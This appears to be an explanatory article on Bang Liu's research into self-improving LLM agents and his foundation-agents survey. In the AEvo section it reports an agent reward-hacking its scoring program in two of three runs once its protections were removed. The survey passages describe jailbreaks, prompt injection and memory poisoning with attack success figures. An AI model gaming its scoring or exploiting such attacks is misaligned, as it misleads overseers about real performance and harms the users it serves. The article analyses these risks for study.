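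In one trial, the task was to write a novel. A direct call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an apology and some advice on planning a book. After eight rounds, AFlow had produced a workflow that wrote an outline, then character profiles, then chapters, totaling 27,000 words. GPT-4o gave the first round 12 points out of 20, whereas human reviewers gave it 2. Both scored the eighth round highest, with 20 points from GPT-4o and 19.3 from the human reviewers.

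This is encouraging, because the search depends mostly on the judge ranking attempts correctly. But this was only one prompt, and a judge that gives 12 points to something people consider nearly worthless could easily mislead a longer search.

Other researchers have since extended the method. *A^2Flow* (2025) replaces the hand-written operators with ones the system generates itself. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) applies a similar search to packages of agent skills, with separate stages for their structure and content.

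### Re-planning on a computer

Once AFlow has found a workflow, that workflow runs the same code for every problem. This works better for exam questions than for operating a computer, where a window may fail to open or a button may have moved. Xiaoqiang Wang and Liu worked on this difficulty in *OSCAR: Operating System Control via State-Aware Reasoning and Re-Planning*, which dblp also lists at ICLR 2025.

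OSCAR operates a computer through a state machine, a program with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. An agent might, for example, move from planning to acting to checking the result. If an error message appears when it tries to save a file, it can return to planning and choose another folder. This re-planning changes what the agent does next without changing the system that makes the plans.

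### Editing the search itself

In Liu's 2026 papers on self-improving agents, an LLM can change the software around a model, which *Raven* (2026) calls a harness. A harness includes the model's tools, memory, limits and checks. *Raven* classes AFlow as a method that improves only part of a harness. AFlow's search procedure also stays the same throughout, so if its way of selecting or modifying workflows stops working, the remaining rounds may produce nothing useful.

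Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, add a second agent that can rewrite the search procedure. Mila (2026) lists the paper among its researchers' posters for the December 2026 NeurIPS conference in Sydney. The system, AEvo, alternates between two phases. First, a "meta-agent" reads the history of attempts, scores, failures and costs, and edits the procedure. The new procedure then runs for several rounds before the meta-agent steps in again. If $\Pi_r$ is the procedure after round $r$, $o_r$ a summary of the history and $M$ the meta-agent, the edit is

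$$a_r = M(o_r), \qquad \Pi_{r+1} = \text{Edit}(\Pi_r, a_r)$$

In one run on abstract puzzles, the first procedure kept rewriting the best agent so far. The meta-agent changed the procedure to produce several answers and score them, then fixed a fault that had blocked feedback. When progress stalled again, it discarded old feedback and prompted for more varied attempts. This produced a stronger agent, but the meta-agent's next two edits made things worse.

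With Gemini 3 Flash running the finished agents, AEvo scored 53.8% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 47.0% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. AFlow scored 44.3% and 31.8%. The best earlier methods on each benchmark scored 44.3% and 36.0%, so AEvo's relative gain over them averaged 26%.

The comparison uses equal numbers of rounds, but AEvo cost about three times as much per round as these methods. A larger budget might not have helped AFlow much, though, since it reached its best scores in rounds 11 and 14 of 20.

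The team also tested AEvo on an engineering exercise from Anthropic, where the goal is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible on a simulated chip. With GPT-5.4, AEvo reached 1,138 cycles in 100 rounds. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 1,667 with the same model and found its best solution in round 4. AEvo only tied with Codex on a circle-packing problem.

AEvo prevents both agents from inspecting or altering the scoring program. When Zhang and colleagues removed the harness from the engineering exercise, the agent resorted to reward hacking in two of three runs, exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In the third, it found a valid solution of 1,167 cycles. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why an agent that can edit its own search should not control its own scoring.

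### Memory that rewrites its own code

*MemCodex* (Wang and Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's memory. Liu is the corresponding author, and Wang also co-authored OSCAR with him. An agent that works with someone for months can't reread every conversation before each answer, and a summary may leave out a detail it needs.

MemCodex stores the full record and builds three layers on top of it: summaries, a graph of dated facts, and skills, which are short programs for recurring procedures. A search starts with the skills and works down, stopping when there is enough evidence. Every item links to the messages it came from. In one of the paper's examples, a summary about a woman named Caroline omits Paris, but its links lead back to the message that mentions the city.

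Five functions in each layer control what it stores and how a search moves through it. In each round, an LLM makes new versions of the memory by rewriting one function or switching a layer on or off. MemCodex accepts a new version only if accuracy doesn't fall and the amount of text the agent reads doesn't rise. The new version must also reduce that text or raise accuracy by a statistically significant amount. MemCodex archives accepted versions so it can return to an older one after a dead end.

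With the open model Qwen3.5-27B, MemCodex averaged 60.8% on four memory benchmarks. The best competing system, MemPro, scored 55.2% and gave the agent 3.4 times as much text to read. The 10.1% improvement reported in the abstract is again relative, and equals 5.6 percentage points.

Self-rewriting accounts for only part of MemCodex's lead. The initial version already scored 56.8%, and rewriting added 4.0 points. A separate neural memory, which the search doesn't modify, contributes 2.0 points to the final score. When the team built up the layers one by one, the graph of facts added 2.5 points, so the structures of Liu's early work are still useful here.

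Every accepted edit that the paper lists for LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, reduced the amount of text, so each would have been accepted even without a significant gain in accuracy. The results on unseen questions are therefore better evidence than the significance test that the improvement is real. Of the 5.8 points gained on LoCoMo during the search, 3.7 carried over to those questions. When Wang and Liu held out entire conversations and records, the rewriting still added 3.4 points on average across the four benchmarks.

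### The MetaGPT collaborators

AFlow and AEvo came out of Liu's collaboration with the group around MetaGPT. Its most regular members are Chenglin Wu of the company DeepWisdom, Yuyu Luo of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), and Jiayi Zhang, who has both affiliations. Sirui Hong and Jinyu Xiang, also of DeepWisdom, co-wrote several of the papers. Wu and Hong, but not Liu, also co-wrote the original MetaGPT paper.

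Zhang is the first author of both *AFlow* and *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, and Wu and Luo are *AFlow*'s corresponding authors. Liu is twelfth of 14 authors on *AFlow* and eleventh of 13 on the preprint of *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*. dblp lists him twelfth of 13 on *ReCode*, a 2025 paper on combining planning and action. He is third of 28 on *Data Interpreter*, about a data science agent, but most of that list is alphabetical by first name.

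None of this shows how much he contributed to each paper, but it makes "Liu's AFlow" a misleading description, especially as the acknowledgements name only Chinese funders. The main exception to his usual place in the MetaGPT group's author lists is the 2025 foundation agents survey, on which he is first and Wu is last. The work from his own Montréal group is easier to connect with him. He is the last author, usually the senior researcher's place, on OPEx, the murder-mystery study, OSCAR and MemCodex.

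## The foundation agents survey and Liu's public views on AI safety, 2025–2026

Most of Liu's papers on agents improve one part of a system, such as its workflow or its memory. In March 2025, he and 46 co-authors tried to describe the whole system in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The survey reviews research on LLM agents in about 190 pages, with more than 1,400 references. Its authors listed affiliations with 19 institutions, including MetaGPT, Argonne National Laboratory and Google DeepMind.

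Liu and colleagues added a 48th author in their August 2025 revision. The work, which they call both a survey and a book, has four parts. Part I compares the components of an agent with functions of the human brain. Part II covers self-improving agents, including automated workflow design, the problem AFlow addresses. Part III covers groups of agents, and Part IV covers safety.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) cites the foundation agents survey, as does *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing. The survey's companion reading list had about 2,200 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Context Awesome's *awesome foundation agents*.

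### What a foundation agent is

Liu and colleagues define a foundation agent as an autonomous system that perceives many kinds of signals, keeps learning from experience and reasons towards complex, long-term goals. It should work without step-by-step human help and can team up with other agents. The definition describes a target, as their conclusion still places general-purpose agents that can handle a wide range of human-level tasks in the future.

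Xiaoqian Liu and co-authors had already used the term "foundation agents" in 2024 for general-purpose decision models. According to RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025), part of a magazine series that republishes the book, Bang Liu and his co-authors differ by explicitly modeling an agent's "mental state". This is the information the agent carries from one step to the next: memories, goals, a model of the world, reward signals and something like emotions.

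They describe the agent's behaviour as a loop. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dental appointment to a free afternoon. At time $t$, the agent's surroundings are in state $s_t$. Here, that is the clinic's booking page, which shows openings on Tuesday and Thursday beside an advert. The mental state from the previous step, $M_{t-1}$, contains the goal and the person's diary. The loop then runs as follows:

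1. Perception, $P$, turns the page into an observation: $o_t = P(s_t, M_{t-1})$. Because the goal is in $M_{t-1}$, the agent picks out the openings and ignores the advert.
2. Learning, $L$, updates the mental state: $M_t = L(M_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action, opening the page. The agent now has both openings in memory, along with a diary that shows a meeting on Tuesday.
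3. Reasoning, $R$, chooses the next action: $a_t = R(M_t)$. The agent decides on Thursday.
4. Execution, $E$, converts the decision into something the computer can carry out: $a'_t = E(a_t)$. This is a click on the Thursday button.
5. The environment changes according to a transition function, $T$: $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a'_t)$. The page either confirms the booking or reports that someone else has just taken the slot, and the loop starts again.

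Learning and reasoning together make up cognition, $C$, so steps 2 and 3 combine into $(M_t, a_t) = C(M_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. An action can also be internal, such as planning which clinic to try next. The emotion component might give the task higher priority if the person has a toothache, although Liu and colleagues don't equate such signals with conscious feelings.

The loop is general enough to include as a special case the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information. Because almost any agent fits the loop, it provides a useful common vocabulary, but it is a weak theory for the same reason and doesn't predict which designs will work better.

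Two features of the definition also make safety harder. First, reward signals in the loop are part of the agent's mental state, rather than fixed from outside by the designer as in the standard model. Because these signals can change along with the agent's goals, it may be difficult to hold the agent to its original purpose. Second, an agent that keeps learning may drift away from the version its developers tested. For this reason, according to RealKM, companies often keep the core model fixed and allow changes only in side modules.

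### Threats inside and outside the agent

In Part IV, Liu and colleagues sort threats by location. Intrinsic threats exploit weaknesses in the agent's own components: the LLM, which they call its brain, and the modules for perception and action. Extrinsic threats arise when the agent deals with memory, its environment or other agents. A 2026 instalment from RealKM has the same division. Applied to the dental appointment, it might look like this:

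| Location | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Intrinsic | The model invents an opening that the clinic never offered |
| Perception | Intrinsic | An altered image makes the agent misread the date |
| Action | Intrinsic | A calendar tool with too much access deletes other appointments |
| Memory | Extrinsic | Someone plants a false note that the clinic has moved |
| Environment | Extrinsic | A fake booking page collects the person's health details |
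| Other agents | Extrinsic | The clinic's agent makes an error that spreads to other bookings |

The LLM gets the most space because an error there can affect every later decision. Its weaknesses include jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model break its rules), prompt injection (instructions slipped into its input), invented facts, poisoned training data and leaks of private information.

Experiments support many of these warnings. In one the survey cites, attackers steered a model's answers 90% of the time by planting five texts per question in a large database. In another, attackers stole personal information from web agents in up to 70% of attempts. Both figures come from test attacks, so they show that the weaknesses exist but don't measure how often anyone exploits them outside tests.

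The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Memory is part of the agent's mental state in the loop but an external database in Part IV. Liu and colleagues also cite the same paper on attacks against web agents under the LLM, action and environment headings. The overlap matters little to someone defending an agent, who should check all three places anyway, but it would be a bigger problem for anyone counting incidents by type.

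Liu and colleagues emphasise defences that don't require retraining the model, since developers can add these cheaply after release. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, and a person should confirm risky steps such as payments. The dental agent, for instance, could have permission to add diary entries but not to delete them. They consider such measures insufficient on their own and also want developers to train safer models.

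### Misalignment without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Liu and colleagues use "misalignment" for behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended. In one of their examples, an agent told to clean a room throws everything into a closet. They also use the word for cases where someone uses an agent to do harm, such as by having it write phishing emails, which is closer to ordinary misuse.

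They express the degree of misalignment as a gap between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{align}}(y,x)=\left|R^*(y\mid x,\mathcal{A})-R(y\mid x,\mathcal{A})\right|$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of safety and ethical guidelines. $R^*$ is the score that a perfect judge would give, and $R$ is the score the output actually receives.

Suppose a perfect judge would give the stuffed closet 0.2, but the real scoring program checks only for a clear floor and gives it 0.9, a gap of 0.7. Correcting the program so that it also gives 0.2 reduces the gap to zero, although the room is no tidier. Read literally, the formula therefore detects bad scoring and can miss bad behaviour. It also cannot be calculated exactly, because nobody has a perfect judge.

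The reward hacking in Liu's later AEvo experiments clearly counts as misalignment, which the survey discusses in its chapter on the LLM. The remedies listed there are mainly better prompts, output filters and changes to how the model generates text. AEvo's remedy was to keep the agent away from the scoring program, which is closer to the survey's advice on permissions in the next chapter, so someone who looked only under "misalignment" could miss the simplest solution.

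### Superalignment

Liu and colleagues use "superalignment" to mean building long-term goals directly into how an agent makes decisions. The term usually refers to the problem of controlling AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. They contrast their approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model during training according to people's judgements of its answers. They argue that human feedback favours answers that look right immediately, oversimplifies long tasks and leaves loopholes for the agent to exploit.

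Their alternative is a composite objective with three terms:

- Task performance: the dental agent books an appointment.
- Goal adherence: the new time suits the person's longer-term plans, such as a check-up every six months.
- Norm compliance: the agent doesn't invent an emergency to get an earlier slot.

They give no equation for combining the terms. Separating them would make some failures easier to diagnose, since an agent that lied to the clinic would score well on the first term and badly on the third. But someone still has to decide how much each term counts, and an agent could exploit a loophole in any of them. For example, a program that checks for lies by looking for certain words would miss a lie that didn't use them.

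Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They list four unsolved problems: how to specify human values, balance the terms, update goals as values change, and keep small subgoals consistent with the larger aim. They also describe the evidence for superalignment as strong, but their one-paragraph section on it cites several studies without describing an experiment or giving a result, so superalignment as they present it is a proposal.

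### Does safety keep up with capability?

Researchers have found fairly regular "scaling laws" for how a model's performance improves as it grows. Liu and colleagues want a similar law for safety that would show mathematically how much protective measures must grow to keep risk acceptable as models become more capable. They call this the safety scaling law but give no formula for it.

The findings they cite don't support a single law relating capability to safety either. They write that more capable models inherently face higher risks, but they also report that open-source models with better general performance tend to be safer, while the reverse is often true of commercial models. Safety doesn't change strictly linearly with model size, and it also depends on the quality of the training data.

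The chapter doesn't adequately explain some of its figures. It attributes 42% of the variation in safety to model size and 68% to data quality, a total of 110%. This is possible if the two factors overlap, as they would if larger models also tended to have better data, but the chapter doesn't explain how the shares were calculated. It also reports that models optimised for helpfulness have 37% more safety-critical failures, without giving a sample size or method.

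The evidence for a trade-off during training is clearer. In a comparison of several methods that train models to prefer safe responses, most made the models significantly safer but weakened their general performance, particularly in mathematics. The chapter describes one response, which lets users choose the balance by adding a label to their request. The label sets one level for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A model asked how to make a potion could then give a scientist technical details and a teenager a more cautious answer. Liu and colleagues concede that it is hard to control the two levels independently, partly because many training examples are both safe and helpful.

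For future development, Liu and his coauthors turn to the AI-45° rule, which other researchers had proposed. It holds that progress should follow a 45-degree line on a chart of capability against safety, so that both advance at the same pace. The rule can guide priorities, but it can't serve as a measurement until people agree on units, because doubling the scale of either axis would change the angle without making any system safer.

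The rule has two kinds of limit. "Yellow lines" are warning thresholds above which a model needs stricter testing and safeguards. "Red lines" mark dangers that developers should not allow. Liu and colleagues list five: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception.

The first of these conflicts with their hope, stated in the conclusion, for agents that "continuously self-evolve" through contact with people and data. Part II is also largely about methods for self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if people approve and limit the changes, as AEvo's designers did by protecting the scoring program. But the safety scaling chapter doesn't specify what self-improvement is acceptable, which is the question that matters most for Liu's research.

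### Household hazards in ReactHuman

Liu returned to safety in a more concrete setting with *ReactHuman* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that might one day control household robots. He is the last of its eight authors, who include Dekun Wu, who worked with him on the murder-mystery study and the survey.

In each test, a multimodal LLM, which can process images as well as text, controls a simulated humanoid facing a sudden danger. The right reaction depends on the object, since it may be sensible to catch a slipping plate but not a falling knife. The benchmark has 17 families of events and more than 1,000 scenes, all exactly reproducible, so researchers can test different models on the same emergency.

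Some objects are deliberately misleading, such as an anvil made of foam and an apple made of steel. A model that relies on appearance might dodge the harmless anvil and try to catch the heavy apple. The simulator calculates their motion 240 times per simulated second, which gives the team an exact record of the physics without human labelling. Five measures assess whether each reaction was reasonable, safe and consistent with the physics.

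In the survey's terms, many of these failures would be intrinsic threats, because the agent misperceives an object or chooses an unsuitable action with no attacker involved. ReactHuman also tests how agents respond to a danger already under way, such as a falling knife, which many household safety tests leave out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, which has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. Agents refused only 5–10% of the dangerous instructions. An agent could do well on SafeAgentBench by refusing such instructions and still react badly in ReactHuman, where refusing doesn't help.

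According to the same review, household safety tests are still run mostly in simulators. ReactHuman also uses simulation, whereas a real robot would have to cope with motor delays, poor lighting and people moving around it. Li and colleagues suggest using the benchmark for training as well as diagnosis. That could be valuable, but a model trained on these 17 families might learn their particular patterns, so a fair test would need hazards that were not in its training data.

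### What Liu himself has said

Liu's views are difficult to separate from those of his co-authors. He is the survey's first author and one of its five corresponding authors, and he submitted both versions. The title page of the first version also marks him as a major contributor, along with about a third of the authors, but neither it nor the acknowledgements list who wrote each chapter. The second author, Xinfeng Li of Nanyang Technological University, had co-written another 2025 survey on threats to LLM agents, so he may have had a large part in the safety chapters.

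Liu and his colleagues write that AI should support people's abilities rather than replace human roles entirely, and that human oversight is essential to keep powerful systems under control. They also predict that networks of people and agents will share knowledge and make discoveries on a scale that was previously impossible. In their chapter on safety scaling, they endorse warning thresholds and stricter testing for advanced systems, but they don't call for a particular law or a pause in development.

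Mila's profile of Liu lists his research topics as data mining, deep learning, generative models, learning on graphs and natural language processing, but not safety. A brief English-language search found no interview or personal statement from him about catastrophic risk, regulation or the pace of AI development. He may have discussed these subjects elsewhere, including in French or Chinese.
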